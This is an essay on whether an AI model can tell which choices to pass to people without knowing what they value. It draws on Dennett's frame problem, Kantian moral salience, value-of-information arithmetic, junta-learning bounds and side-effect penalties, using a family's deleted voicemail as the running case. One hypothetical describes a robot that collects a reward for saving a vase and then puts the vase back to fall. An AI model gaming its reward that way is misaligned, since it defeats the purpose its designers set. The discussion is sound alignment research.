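This is the salience objection. Philosophers call a feature *salient* when it deserves attention. The first two premises are hard to deny. The third looks too strong, because a smoke alarm reliably detects fires without any knowledge of what people care about. But its designers knew that people want to avoid being burned. If knowledge that designers build into an AI counts as the AI's own, the third premise can still be true.

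A bigger problem is that "know what people care about" can mean two things. A house-sitter who phones the owners about a box of letters knows that people often treasure old letters, but not whether these owners want these ones. The strong version of the objection says that recognizing that a choice matters requires knowing everything the AI would need to resolve it by itself. The weak version says it requires only some broad knowledge, like the house-sitter's. The strong version would defeat the plan, while the weak version would make it more demanding, by an amount that depends on how much broad knowledge is needed.

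### Meno's puzzle

The strong version has a precursor in Plato's dialogue *Meno*. Socrates says he doesn't know what virtue is and proposes to look for it. Meno asks how Socrates can look for something when he has no idea what it is, and how he would recognize it if he found it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma in which nobody can search for what they know, because they already have it, or for what they don't know, because they don't know what to look for.

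In the shared drive example, the dilemma is that an assistant that knows the family treasures the voicemail doesn't need to ask, and one that doesn't know will never think to ask.

A common reply is that people can know enough about a thing to look for it without having it. Someone who has lost their keys knows what the keys look like but not where they are. A detective knows that somebody broke the window but not who. The house-sitter is in the same position, which already counts against the strong version. But part of the puzzle remains, because someone who has never heard of keys can't look for them.

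### The bomb on the wagon

In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett tells a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. But the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew this, but hadn't worked out that the bomb would come along.

The designers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its plans before it acts. It has just proved that pulling the wagon won't change the color of the walls, and is starting a proof about how many times the wheels will turn, when the bomb goes off. They teach a third robot to separate relevant effects from irrelevant ones. The bomb goes off while this robot is still outside the room, adding to a list of thousands of effects to ignore.

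Dennett calls this the *frame problem*, a name that AI researchers first used for a narrower problem. A robot that reasons in formal logic needs to be told that painting a cup doesn't move it and moving it doesn't change its color. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 properties, that would take nearly 100,000 statements. According to *The Frame Problem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers have more or less solved this technical version by finding ways to have the robot assume that things stay the same unless something changes them.

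The wider problem is how to tell what is relevant. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, it can then fill the cup, and the shelf is clear. The first effect matters if the robot's job is to make tea, and the second matters if its job is to clean the cupboard. So relevance depends on what somebody wants, as in the second premise.

Dennett argues that better knowledge of the facts wouldn't solve this. Suppose the second robot knew the exact probability of every effect of pulling the wagon: 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, 0.999996 that the room will contain no live elephants, and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. The bomb matters because it would destroy the battery, and the noise might matter too if a baby were asleep next door. A robot that could predict all this perfectly but didn't know what was at stake would have no reason to pay more attention to the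 bomb than to the elephants.

This supports the weak version of the objection, but Dennett's worry goes further. The designers could give the robot a complete list of everything worth caring about, and the bomb might still go off before the robot found the one effect that involves something on the list. Knowing what people care about may be necessary for noticing that a choice matters, but it isn't enough. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, a search engine can find every web page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but that doesn't explain how a machine would work out that bananas and mandolins were relevant. Similarly, the assistant could quickly look up the voicemail's phone number in the family's email, but it would first have to think of looking there.

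The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that this leads to a regress. A machine needs to know what situation it is in to tell which features are relevant, but it can recognize the situation only by its relevant features. The assistant would have to realize that the clean-up touched on a death in the family before it knew to look for signs of one.

People don't fully solve this problem either. Dennett remarks that even clever people overlook large flaws in their plans, and that they compensate by checking often and remembering stories about other people's mistakes. The frame problem also arose for machines that store facts as separate sentences and reason through them one at a time, which isn't how language models work. Given the wagon story, any leading model would flag that the bomb will come out with the battery. But Dennett's story mentions little apart from a robot, a battery, a wagon and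 a bomb, so he has already picked out the facts that matter, just as the father has when he asks about Grandma's last voicemail.

### Rules for noticing

Moral philosophers met a similar problem in Immanuel Kant's ethics. Kant's test for an action is roughly whether everyone could act on the principle behind it. People have to describe an action before they can test it, and Elizabeth Anscombe objected that any action has many true descriptions. *Practical judgment as reflective judgment* (Vaccarino Bremner, 2022) retells her example of a man pumping poisoned water into a house. He is moving his arm, operating a pump, replenishing the water supply and poisoning the inhabitants. His action passes Kant's test if it is described as moving his arm but fails if it is described as poisoning the inhabitants.

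The assistant's action can likewise be described as freeing up space, deleting an old audio file, or destroying the last recording of a grandmother's voice. If the assistant checks its plan under either of the first two descriptions, it will find nothing wrong, however good its principles are.

Barbara Herman, a Kantian philosopher, answers that people also have *rules of moral salience*, which they acquire growing up. These rules draw their attention to things like lies, promises and people in need of help. Vaccarino Bremner quotes Herman's remark that these are "not themselves moral rules". They help people see what to take into account, but don't determine what to do about it.

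This is close to the division of labor that the plan needs. Tsu (2020), in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, objects that Herman's rules are simple and leave out exceptions, so they will pick out things that don't matter. A nurse who takes blood causes pain, and players in a bluffing game lie to each other, but neither case calls for moral attention. For an AI that asks, these would be false alarms, which do little harm if there aren't too many of them.

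A rule about what to *do* does need its exceptions, and Tsu shows how quickly they multiply for promises. People should keep a promise unless someone forced them to make it, but they should still keep it if the person who forced them was trying to protect innocent lives. They shouldn't keep a promise to strangle a neighbor's cat, and they needn't keep one if the other person no longer wants them to. A rule for flagging can simply be "flag the choice if somebody made a promise". People can follow that rule without knowing how all the exceptions work, which is a further reason to doubt the strong version of the objection.

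Misses are a more serious problem for such rules. Tsu imagines someone who has promised his girlfriend to wear yellow shoelaces on their date. The color of his shoelaces now matters, but nobody would put shoelaces on a list of morally important things. Herman could reply that they matter only because of the promise, and promises are on the list. Similarly, a list for the assistant could include last recordings of people who have died, but the assistant would still have to work out that this file, named with a string of digits, is one. Tsu adds that someone who takes the promise seriously can still forget the shoelaces after a long day.

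John McDowell doubts that any such list could be complete, because he thinks the things that matter morally may have nothing in common that anyone could state in non-moral terms. In his view, people see what a situation requires because they have grown up sharing a way of life with others. The same sensitivity lets a kind person notice that a friend is upset and see how to respond, without a separate step of consulting her values. If that were true of everything that matters, an AI that could detect a question of value could also resolve it, and the strong version of the objection would be right.

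Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reply that people learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, which they couldn't do if the cases followed no pattern. Tsu answers that the cases need only loosely resemble typical examples, without following a strict rule. It makes little difference to the assistant who is right, because it can learn from examples on either account. Examples of what people find important reveal a lot about what they care about. But if McDowell is right, no engineer can write down a complete list of what matters in terms of file sizes and dates.

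Another Kantian, Onora O'Neill, separates noticing from deciding. People have to notice that a child is being bullied before they can consider stepping in, and then they still have to decide whether to. Vaccarino Bremner objects that seeing the situation as bullying rather than teasing already suggests that stepping in is right. It does, but a new teacher might recognize the bullying and still worry that stepping in would make it worse for the child later. She might also be unsure whether it is bullying or teasing. In both cases she doesn't know what to do, but she has noticed enough to ask a colleague.

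### What asking is worth

Decision theory gives a more exact way to test the two versions. The *value of information* is how much better one expects to do by learning something before choosing:

value of asking = E[max U(a)] − max E[U(a)]

Here a is an action, such as deleting a file, and U(a) is how good that action is, given what the principal values. The assistant is unsure what the principal values, so E averages over the possibilities, weighted by how likely the assistant thinks each one is. In the first term, the assistant finds out what the principal values and then picks the best action. In the second, it has to choose one action without finding out.

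Suppose deleting a worthless file gains 1 point, deleting a treasured one loses 1,000, and keeping either kind scores 0. The assistant thinks there is a 0.0005 chance, or one in 2,000, that the family treasures the voicemail. If it can't ask, its options are worth:

delete: 0.9995 × 1 − 0.0005 × 1,000 = 0.4995

keep: 0

So it would delete the voicemail. If it can ask, it will delete the file when the family says it is worthless and keep it when they say it is treasured:

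ask first: 0.9995 × 1 + 0.0005 × 0 = 0.9995

Asking is therefore worth 0.9995 − 0.4995 = 0.5 points. If interrupting the family costs less than that, the assistant should ask.

An assistant with no notion of sentimental value has never considered that a recording could matter because of whose voice is on it, so it gives that possibility a chance of 0. By its calculation, deleting the file is worth 1 point whether or not it asks first, so asking adds nothing and it never asks. It has done the calculation correctly, so its failure to ask isn't carelessness.

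More evidence wouldn't help this assistant. Under Bayes' rule, evidence can only multiply the chance it started with, so a chance of zero stays zero. Even after reading the grandmother's obituary and every email about the funeral, it would still assign no value to asking.

The value of asking depends on the chance like this:

| Chance that the family treasures the file | Without asking, the assistant would | Value of asking |
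|---|---|---|
| 0 | delete it | 0 |
| 0.0001 | delete it | 0.1 |
| 0.0005 | delete it | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | keep it | 0.999 |
| 0.2 | keep it | 0.8 |
| 1 | keep it | 0 |

The top and bottom rows are the two halves of Meno's dilemma. An assistant that is certain either way gains nothing by asking, but in all the rows between, asking has some value.

So the strong version of the objection is false. Even if the assistant puts the probability that the family treasures the voicemail at only 0.0005, it still has a good reason to ask. It would have no reason to ask if it already knew whether they did.

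The weak version is right, however. The assistant doesn't need to know whether the family treasures the voicemail, but it does need to consider that they might, and to have a rough idea of the stakes. If it put the loss at 500 or 2,000 points instead of 1,000, asking would be worth 0.25 or about 1 point, and with a penalty of 0.1 points for asking, it would ask either way. But if it thought losing a treasured voicemail was only ten times as bad as deleting a worthless one is good, asking would be worth 0.005 points, and it would delete the voicemail without asking.

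Designers might try to get around this by giving the assistant one vague hypothesis, that any file might be precious for reasons it doesn't understand. It would then give all 40,000 files the same 0.0005 chance of being precious, and asking about each one would be worth 0.5. It would ask about every file or about none, depending on how much of a burden each question is.

To be selective, the assistant has to estimate different chances that the family treasures different files. Suppose it has learned that families treasure one in five last recordings of people who have died, but only one in 10,000 ordinary audio files. Asking is worth 0.8 for the first kind and 0.1 for the second. If the burden of a question is 0.3, the assistant will ask about the voicemail but not the ordinary files, provided it knows whose voice is on the voicemail.

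A broad question, such as "Is there anything on here you'd hate to lose?", would take very little effort. The father would probably mention the wedding video. He may well have forgotten that the voicemail is on the drive. If so, only a question about that file would save it.

The agents that ask a mentor for help don't need hypotheses about what the mentor values, but in the shared drive case, their measure of similarity would have to include the same kind of knowledge about values.

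The formula also explains why the AI researcher Stuart Russell and others want to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn by watching and asking them. In a workshop draft, *Aligning AI with Human Values*, Ruth Chang (2025) objects that such a machine will eventually treat its learning as finished, even though what it has learned may not match what people want. An assistant approaches that point if it asks whether it can delete each of a hundred ordinary recordings and is told yes every time. As its remaining doubt shrinks toward zero, so does the value the formula gives to asking about the next recording, even though that recording may be the voicemail.

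### Passing hard choices to people

Chang instead wants machines to recognize hard choices and pass them to people, and she told Cherwell that alignment can't be achieved without this. Her definition of a hard choice is slightly narrower than Wang's. The options must be *on a par*, meaning very different but roughly equal in value, with neither better and no exact tie.

Suppose the drive has room for only one of two collections, the father's scans of his parents' slides or the footage of his daughter's first film. He knows exactly what is in both and finds neither better. They aren't exactly equal either, because then one extra minute of good footage would settle the choice, and it doesn't. Chang's *Human in the Loop!* argues, as Wang does, that current AI design does not allow for choices like this.

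Chang's draft uses hiring to illustrate what a machine would have to represent to do better. The machine would need a list of the values that matter in this kind of choice, such as productivity, creativity and loyalty. Experts would pick these separately for each kind of situation, since a good factory manager and a good philosophy professor need different qualities. The machine would also need a measure of how each candidate does on each value, and of roughly how important the values are relative to each other. Chang suggests expressing that importance as a range instead of a single number. The machine would also need "on a par" as a possible result, alongside better, worse and equal.

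She insists that the machine work with judgments about the values themselves rather than convenient substitutes. One of her examples is a health-care program that flagged patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Black patients tended to get less care unless they were much sicker, so their costs understated how ill they were, and the program missed more than half of the Black patients it should have flagged. This detection system failed because its designers had chosen the wrong measure of what mattered.

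Wang suggests a simple way to turn a range of weights into a flag. The machine contains several scoring models, each of which weighs the values in a different but reasonable way. If they all prefer the same option, the machine chooses it. If they disagree, the choice is hard. Suppose Arun scores 9 for productivity and 4 for teamwork, Bing scores 6 and 8, and it is reasonable to give productivity anywhere from 40% to 70% of the weight:

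| | Productivity counts for 40% | Productivity counts for 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Arun | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Bing | 7.2 | 6.6 |

The models give conflicting results, so the machine asks for guidance. Raising Arun's teamwork score from 4 to 5 would give him 6.6 under one model and 7.8 under the other, and the results would still conflict. As with the extra minute of footage, a small improvement doesn't settle a hard choice.

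The hiring committee can respond by committing to one of the values, such as productivity. The machine then raises the weight of productivity just enough to put Arun ahead, and uses the new weight from then on. Chang argues that even perfect predictions of what the committee would say can't replace this step, because the commitment itself creates a new reason for the committee to prefer Arun. If the committee only pretended to commit, the machine would stop flagging some later candidates who were still hard to choose between by the committee's real values. The machine can share people's values only if it flags the same choices as hard that people do.

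A machine like that would have to know a great deal about values. To settle the easy choices itself and recognize the hard ones, it would need a good idea of what is at stake and how much each thing matters. Chang's proposal, like the plans for a modest AI, has the machine pass choices to people, but it doesn't show that a machine can tell which choices to pass on while knowing little about what people care about.

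Her machine also wouldn't ask about the voicemail. It would rate deleting the voicemail as clearly better if the designers left sentimental value off the list for file clean-ups, and keeping it as clearly better if they included sentimental value and the machine can identify the speaker, so the two options are never on a par. The assistant's problem is uncertainty, which Chang distinguishes from hardness. In *Human in the Loop!* she writes that a machine facing uncertainty may always flip a coin, at least as far as the options themselves are concerned. That would be a terrible policy for the voicemail. The 2025 draft has a better suggestion, that the machine can look for more information.

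Value-of-information calculations miss the opposite kind of choice. They treat asking as a way to find out which option is better by the principal's values, but when the father finds the slides and the footage on a par, neither is better. An assistant that understood him perfectly and scored the two collections as equal would see no value in asking and would pick one itself. Chang would have it ask anyway, because the choice is the father's to make. To detect both kinds of choice, an assistant would need both reasons for asking.

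Chang and colleagues are trying to build such a system with a public research grant, which Oxford's Faculty of Law describes in *The Parity Model*. Wang objects that handing over every hard choice would defeat the purpose of machines that have to act fast, such as self-driving cars. Chang accepts that her approach may be too slow for some uses, and thinks AI is less suitable for areas of life where hard choices are common.

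Chang wants small systems, each built for situations in which the same values matter, but the shared drive holds tax returns, songs, school essays and letters. The assistant would have to recognize what kind of situation it was in before it could apply the right list of values to a file. For example, it would have to notice that a folder of voicemails was more than a set of old audio files before it could know that sentimental value was relevant.

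## Does knowing which things matter take less than knowing how to weigh them?

To ask useful questions, the assistant needs some knowledge of what people care about. The plan is still attractive if the assistant needs much less knowledge for this than it would need to make the decisions itself. With a few simplifying assumptions, we can calculate both amounts.

Suppose the assistant describes every file by 1,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether it is a recording, whether the speaker has died and whether there is another copy. The family's values are a function that turns those answers into "keep" or "delete", and only 20 of the features affect the result. To detect files that might matter, the assistant has to know which 20 they are. To resolve a choice, it also has to know how they combine.

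### Counting bits

One bit can record the answer to one yes-or-no question. There are about 3.4 × 10^41 ways to choose 20 features from 1,000, and

log₂ C(1000, 20) ≈ 138

so it takes about 138 bits to say which choice is right. Seventeen letters of plain text take up about as much space. How much more the assistant needs for resolution depends on how the features combine:

| How the 20 features combine | Extra bits needed |
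|---|---|
| Each feature has a weight, and the weights add up | 140 |
| Each pair of features has a weight too | 1,470 |
| In any way at all | 1,048,576 |

Each weight takes seven bits, enough for 128 levels of importance, so 20 weights take 140 bits. The second figure comes from the 190 pairs that 20 features form. If the features can combine in any way, each of the 2^20 combinations needs its own "keep" or "delete".

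If weights simply add up, knowing which features matter takes 138 of the 278 bits the assistant needs to decide for itself, or about half. If features can combine in any way, it takes one part in 7,600. Detecting a problem therefore takes far less information than resolving it only if values interact in complicated ways.

Human values interact. A second copy of a file makes the first dispensable, and a promise stops mattering when the other person no longer wants it kept. But people don't have a million separate opinions about files, so the last row of the table is surely too high. Something like the middle row seems more realistic. In that row, detection takes about a twelfth of the total.

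The comparison may understate the advantage of detection, because families probably differ less in which things matter to them than in how much those things matter. Designers could supply one list of features for everyone and let each family set the weights. But a useful flag also requires a rough idea of the stakes, as the value-of-information calculation showed. The comparison also starts with the 1,000 features already listed. Someone has to think of including "the speaker has died", and the assistant has to find out whether it applies to a file whose name is a string of digits.

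### Twenty conditions at once

A short list can still be hard to discover. Suppose a file matters only if it has all 20 features on a list. Anyone who knows this and can name the features knows the whole rule, so detection and resolution require almost the same information.

If each feature is present in half of all files, independently of the others, only one file in 1,048,576 has all 20. An assistant that asks about random files will hear "delete" about a million times before the first "keep". Answers this predictable carry about 0.00002 bits each on average, so collecting 138 bits takes at least 6.7 million questions.

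Asking about one feature at a time doesn't help. The assistant could describe two files that differ only in whether the speaker has died. The father's answers will differ only if the other 19 features are all present, which happens once in 524,288 tries. After 10,000 such pairs, the assistant would very likely have seen no difference, and might reasonably conclude that a speaker's death doesn't matter.

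Once the assistant has a single example of a precious file, it can ask about 1,000 variations of that file, each with one feature switched, and see which switches change the answer from "keep" to "delete". The father could provide the example by mentioning the voicemail, if he remembers that it exists.

Probably nothing that people value depends on exactly 20 conditions, but things whose value depends on a few conditions are common. The voicemail is precious because it is a recording, the speaker is a close relative, she has died, and the family has no other recording of her. If each condition independently holds for one file in ten, about four of the 40,000 files meet all four. Asking about ten random files would give a 0.1% chance of finding one of them.

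### Testing and learning juntas

Computer scientists call a function that depends on at most k of its n variables a *k-junta*. They have worked out how many questions it takes to study such a function when each question reveals its value for one input.

The main trick is a binary search. Suppose the father would keep file A and delete file B, and the two differ in 500 features. At least one of those features must matter. The assistant describes a third file that takes half of the 500 from A and half from B. His answer about this file will differ from his answer about either A or B, which narrows the search to 250 features. Repeating this step finds a feature that matters in about nine questions.

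A fixed pair of files may not reveal every relevant feature, so the methods try many random pairs and accept a small error. They can ignore features as long as this changes the answer in no more than a fraction ε (epsilon) of cases. Blais (2009), in *Testing Juntas Nearly Optimally*, gave a method for testing whether at most k features matter. An older method, by Blum, Hellerstein and Littlestone, learns the whole function. It first finds the relevant features and then asks about every combination of them, as Blais explains in *Testing Juntas*. Leaving out constant factors, the numbers of questions are:

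| Goal | Questions | For 20 of 1,000 features, ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Test whether at most k features matter | k log k + k/ε | about 2,100 |
| Name the features | k log n + k/ε | about 2,200 |
| Learn the whole function | k log n + k/ε + 2^k | about 1,050,000 |

Fischer and colleagues introduced the testing problem in 2004 with a method that takes roughly k²/ε questions. *Classes Testable with O(1/ε) Queries for ε Below an n-Independent Threshold* (2026) lists the later results, including Sağlam's proof that every test needs at least about k log k questions. That leaves little room to improve on Blais's method. The number of questions in a test doesn't depend on n, the number of features, because the test doesn't have to identify the ones that matter. An assistant does have to identify them, but this adds only about 100 questions here.

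These results support the claim when features can combine in any way, because naming the features takes a tiny fraction of the questions needed to learn the function. But the size of that reduction depends on how much error (ε) is allowed. If a file matters only when it has all 20 features, the rule "delete everything" is wrong about one file in a million. With ε at 1%, a method may accept that rule as correct and report that no feature matters. Ruling this out requires an ε below one in a million, which makes k/ε more than 20 million.

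More importantly, the assistant puts every one of these questions to someone who already has the values. The theory assumes that this person answers correctly, and it counts how often the assistant has to ask. It doesn't show that an assistant could find the relevant features by itself. Even 2,200 questions is far more than a family would answer, and with the constants that Blais published, the test could take slightly more than 50,000.

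Designers could ask many families the questions in advance, but a fixed questionnaire is less efficient than one that follows up on earlier answers. *Settling the query complexity of non-adaptive junta testing* (Chen, Servedio and colleagues, 2017) proved that a test with a fixed list needs about k^1.5/ε questions, or roughly 9,000 in this example.

Real values also probably don't depend on exactly 20 features. A few may matter in most cases, while hundreds of others matter occasionally. *New Lower Bounds for Adaptive Tolerant Junta Testing* (Chen and Patel, 2023) proves that the number of questions needed to tell functions that nearly depend on only k variables from functions that are further from doing so grows faster than any fixed power of k and of 1/(the gap between "nearly" and "further"). An earlier method avoids this growth by giving a less precise result, which can be too vague to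 use. For a gap of 10 percentage points and k = 20, it distinguishes functions that nearly depend on only 20 variables from those that aren't close to depending on even about 2,000, which is more than the assistant's whole list.

### Learning from examples

The binary search also needs answers about files that don't exist. The father can't say, for example, whether he would keep a spreadsheet that is sung by a living stranger and has no other copy. A more realistic assistant would learn from files the family has already kept or deleted.

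Beretta, Harms and Koch (2025), in *Feature Selection and Junta Testing are Statistically Equivalent*, worked out how many random examples this takes. They give the case of medical records, where researchers can't make up a patient and see whether the patient has the disease. Leaving out constants and a factor of 1/ε that appears in both, the numbers are:

name the features: √(2^k × log C(n, k)) + log C(n, k)

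learn the whole function: 2^k + log C(n, k)

Finding which 20 of 1,000 features matter takes about 12,000 examples, while learning how to weigh them takes about a million. The square root comes from the same effect that makes two people in a group of 23 likely to share a birthday. To rule out a wrong set of 20 features, the assistant needs two files that match on all 20 but received different answers. The 20 features can combine in about a million ways, but two files will usually match after about a thousand files. The assistant needs 12,000 because it has to rule out every wrong set.

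Naming the features still takes far fewer examples than learning the function, but far more than you might expect from the 138 bits. Beretta and colleagues also proved that recognizing whether only 20 features matter takes as many random examples as finding out which 20.

Identifying the relevant features takes more computation than working out how they combine. *Learning Juntas* (Mossel, O'Donnell and Servedio, 2003) showed that an algorithm that can find one relevant feature can be extended to find the others and fill in the function with comparatively little extra work. Trying every set of 20 features would mean checking about 10^41 sets. The paper's method takes roughly n^(0.7k) steps, and *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (2025) reports that the best method by then took about n^(0.6k), which is 10^36 in this example. Filling in the function afterwards means working out about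 a million entries, which a laptop can do easily.

This is the opposite of what the claim predicts, but it describes the worst case. The hard functions are those where no feature or small group of features has a visible connection with the answer. If people keep recordings of dead relatives more often than other recordings, a program can find that pattern by comparing files with and without the feature. Most of what people value probably leaves patterns like this. Beretta and colleagues cite a proof that, for some kinds of examples, no algorithm can do much better than trying every set, but the proof assumes a stronger version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. OpenAI and Anthropic have published refutations of the original hypothesis. The stronger version implies the original, so it is false too, and the proof no longer rules out a much faster method.

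### Being right or admitting ignorance

An assistant might not need a list of relevant features if it could tell when it didn't know the answer. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes a framework, KWIK, in which an algorithm must either answer correctly or output "I don't know", after which it learns the true answer. A single wrong answer counts as failure, and an algorithm may fail only with some small probability. It must also limit how often it outputs "I don't know", even if an opponent chooses the cases.

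One of their examples is a bar where a certain customer starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. The owner wants to predict fights but doesn't know who either of them is. With 20 customers, there are 380 possible pairs. The algorithm keeps a list of the pairs that fit every night so far. If they all lead to the same prediction for tonight, it makes that prediction. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", and the night's outcome eliminates at least one pair. It can output "I don't know" at most 379 times, whereas an algorithm that memorized the outcome for each group of customers separately might need to observe a million groups.

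This is encouraging for plans that rely on asking. The algorithm can often predict the night's outcome correctly without knowing who the troublemaker is, and it asks only when the remaining possibilities lead to different predictions.

A similar method works when a file's value is the sum of its features' weights. If a file with features A, B and C is worth 3 points to the family and one with only A is worth 1, then a file with only B and C must be worth 2. The assistant can work this out without knowing how B and C divide the points between them. With 1,000 features and exact answers, it needs to output "I don't know" at most 1,000 times.

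People's answers are noisy, however, and for noisy answers the limit that Li and colleagues give grows roughly with the cube of the number of features. The cube is a billion for 1,000 features and 8,000 for 20, and the limit also includes a factor for accuracy. Knowing which features matter therefore makes it much easier to learn how to weigh them.

A rule that requires many features at once is the hard case here too. An algorithm that is allowed mistakes can learn such a rule over n features with at most n + 1 mistakes, by guessing "no" whenever it is unsure. For the assistant, "no" means "delete", so each mistake is a lost file. An algorithm that must never be wrong may have to output "I don't know" about 2^(n/2) times. That is roughly 1,000 times for 20 features, and far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 1,000 features.

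Sayedi and colleagues relaxed the ban on mistakes by allowing a fixed number of them, as *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes. A family might gladly lose five blurry holiday photographs to avoid a thousand questions, but a limit that counts all mistakes equally could also permit losing the voicemail.

The biggest difficulty is that KWIK assumes the truth is among the possibilities the algorithm started with. If the fights break out whenever the local football team loses, the remaining pairs may all give the same wrong prediction, which the algorithm will make with complete confidence. Li and colleagues left this case as an open problem. An assistant whose list of possible values doesn't include voices of the dead would fail in the same way.

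### Learning from a mentor

Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell replaced the list of possible values with a measure of similarity in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. Their agent can ask a mentor, who shows it what to do in the current situation. Let m(x) be what the mentor would do in situation x, and μ(x, a) the chance of avoiding catastrophe if the agent takes action a there. The assumption of local generalization is that

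|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

for some fixed number L. If L is 0.1 and two situations are 0.2 apart, then copying what the mentor did in one of them changes the chance of catastrophe in the other by at most two percentage points.

There is a proof that an agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of situations can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even with a mentor who would always avoid one. The proof divides the situations into many small regions, where knowing the right action in one doesn't help the agent find it in another. An agent that seldom asks never asks about most regions, so it has to guess in them. Each wrong guess adds only a small risk, but over many guesses the total risk becomes large.

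The positive result also assumes that the mentor chooses by a rule from a known class of limited complexity. One measure of complexity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that rules in the class can sort into "yes" and "no" in every possible way. The VC dimension is 21 for rules that add up 20 weights and compare the total with a threshold, and 2^20 (about a million, as in the bit count) for arbitrary rules over 20 yes-or-no features.

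Under this assumption, if no small group of situations is too likely to come up, the agent can follow an ordinary learning algorithm and ask the mentor whenever the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the agent is now considering. As the period gets longer, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor approaches zero, and so does the share of situations in which it asks. This is a much stronger guarantee than a low average risk.

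"Long enough" can be extremely long, however. In the follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, the limit on questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of situations and n the number of dimensions in which they can differ. For a million situations, or 25 clean-ups of 40,000 files, and leaving out other factors, this gives:

| Dimensions | Questions per million situations |
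|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 |
| 5 | 316,000 |
| 20 | 720,000 |
| 1,000 | 993,000 |

The agent asks so often because it needs an earlier answer close to every situation it might meet. Halving the distance between neighboring points on a grid takes twice as many points in one dimension, but about a million times as many in 20 dimensions. Telling the agent which 20 of its 1,000 features matter would reduce the number of questions, but a family would still have far too many to answer. These numbers are upper limits for an agent that starts with no knowledge, so a real one might do much better. The follow-up suggests giving the agent a set of examples beforehand. A language model has in effect read a very large set, though this means it starts with a lot of information about what people value.

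The agent also asks less over time because it learns to make nearly the same choices as the mentor, even though it never learns the payoffs behind them. The theorems show that an agent can start out knowing nothing about what its mentor would do and still be safe, but not that it can keep working safely without learning how to resolve most of the choices it meets.

Several of the assumptions are doubtful for values. The follow-up defends local generalization with the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, a better description of the spots would count them as dissimilar. That is a fair reply, but the better description again has to contain knowledge of what matters. The agent needs only the distances that result from the description, but they must be exactly right. The follow-up compares having such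 distances to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

The theorems also assume that the mentor's way of choosing never changes, but the father's answer about the grandmother's messages changed when she died. He may have been following the same rule all along, to keep the last recording of someone who has died, but the assistant can recognize this only if its description of the situation includes her death.

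The guarantee is only that the assistant will do nearly as well as its mentor. If the assistant asks whether it can delete an old audio file named with a string of digits, the father may say yes without listening to it. The voicemail would then be lost even though the assistant had asked at the right moment.

When there is no good mentor, an agent can still decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) gives an algorithm that learns only where it can be sure a mistake won't be disastrous. The assistant could similarly leave alone any file it isn't sure about. But the paper also proves that if every case is far from all the familiar ones, the agent can't safely find out where acting would do any good. The assistant would then delete nothing, and the drive would still be full.

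## Can warning signs that ignore values do the job?

The main reply to the salience objection is that some signs of importance don't depend on anyone's values. A house-sitter who had never heard of people treasuring letters could still see that burning a box of them can't be undone, and phone the owner first for that reason alone. If an AI could rely on signs like that, it might not need to know even broadly what people care about.

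Between 2015 and 2019, alignment researchers proposed formulas for several such signs. They mostly wanted an AI to avoid whatever the formulas penalized, but an assistant could also treat a high penalty as a reason to ask.

### What can't be undone

A robot crossing a room breaks a vase that it could have walked around. Another robot breaks eggs to make an omelette. Neither can undo what it did, but only the first did something wrong. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted a rule that spares the vase and allows the omelette without mentioning vases or eggs. At each step, their robot receives

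reward − β × d

where d measures how far the robot has moved the world from some baseline, and β sets how much that counts. With a suitable β, saving a few steps isn't worth a vase, but an omelette is worth the eggs.

The simplest d is 1 if the robot can no longer get back to the baseline and 0 if it can. But then the first broken vase brings the maximum penalty, and the robot can break ninety-nine more for free. *Relative reachability* instead averages over every state the world could be in:

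d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

Here N is the number of possible states, and R(x, s) is how easily the robot can get from x to state s, on a scale of 0 (never) to 1.

The choice of baseline matters too. If the baseline is how things were at the start, a robot in a sushi restaurant will take a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer can eat it, because eating is irreversible. If the baseline is what would have happened had the robot never acted, a robot rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to fall. Krakovna and colleagues instead compared each action with doing nothing at that moment, which avoided both problems in their small simulated worlds.

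On the family's shared drive, this measure correctly doesn't flag deleting the video cache, because the editing program can rebuild it. An anomaly detector would have flagged the deletion. Deleting exact duplicates also loses nothing, so the measure doesn't flag that either.

It does much worse on everything else. Suppose each remaining file either exists or doesn't, and nobody can restore a deleted one. Deleting any file rules out the half of all possible states in which that file exists, so the penalty is 0.5 whether the file is the grandmother's voicemail or a junk recording. The second deletion rules out half of the remaining states, for a penalty of 0.25, and the penalty for the eleventh is less than 0.0005. If the assistant has already deleted ten junk recordings, it can therefore delete the voicemail with almost no penalty.

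Krakovna and colleagues note that people value being able to reach some states much more than others. They suggest giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from human feedback. That could solve the problem, but the weights would describe what the family values.

### Irreversibility in working systems

Since 2025, developers have built simpler versions of this sign into AI agents, often to decide when the agent should ask the user. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system in which developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. They label uploading a file "always" and scrolling "never". Clicking a button is a "maybe", so a language model judges whether that particular click needs the user's approval. *POLAR* (2026) uses fixed rules to score whether an agent could undo an action or compensate for it.

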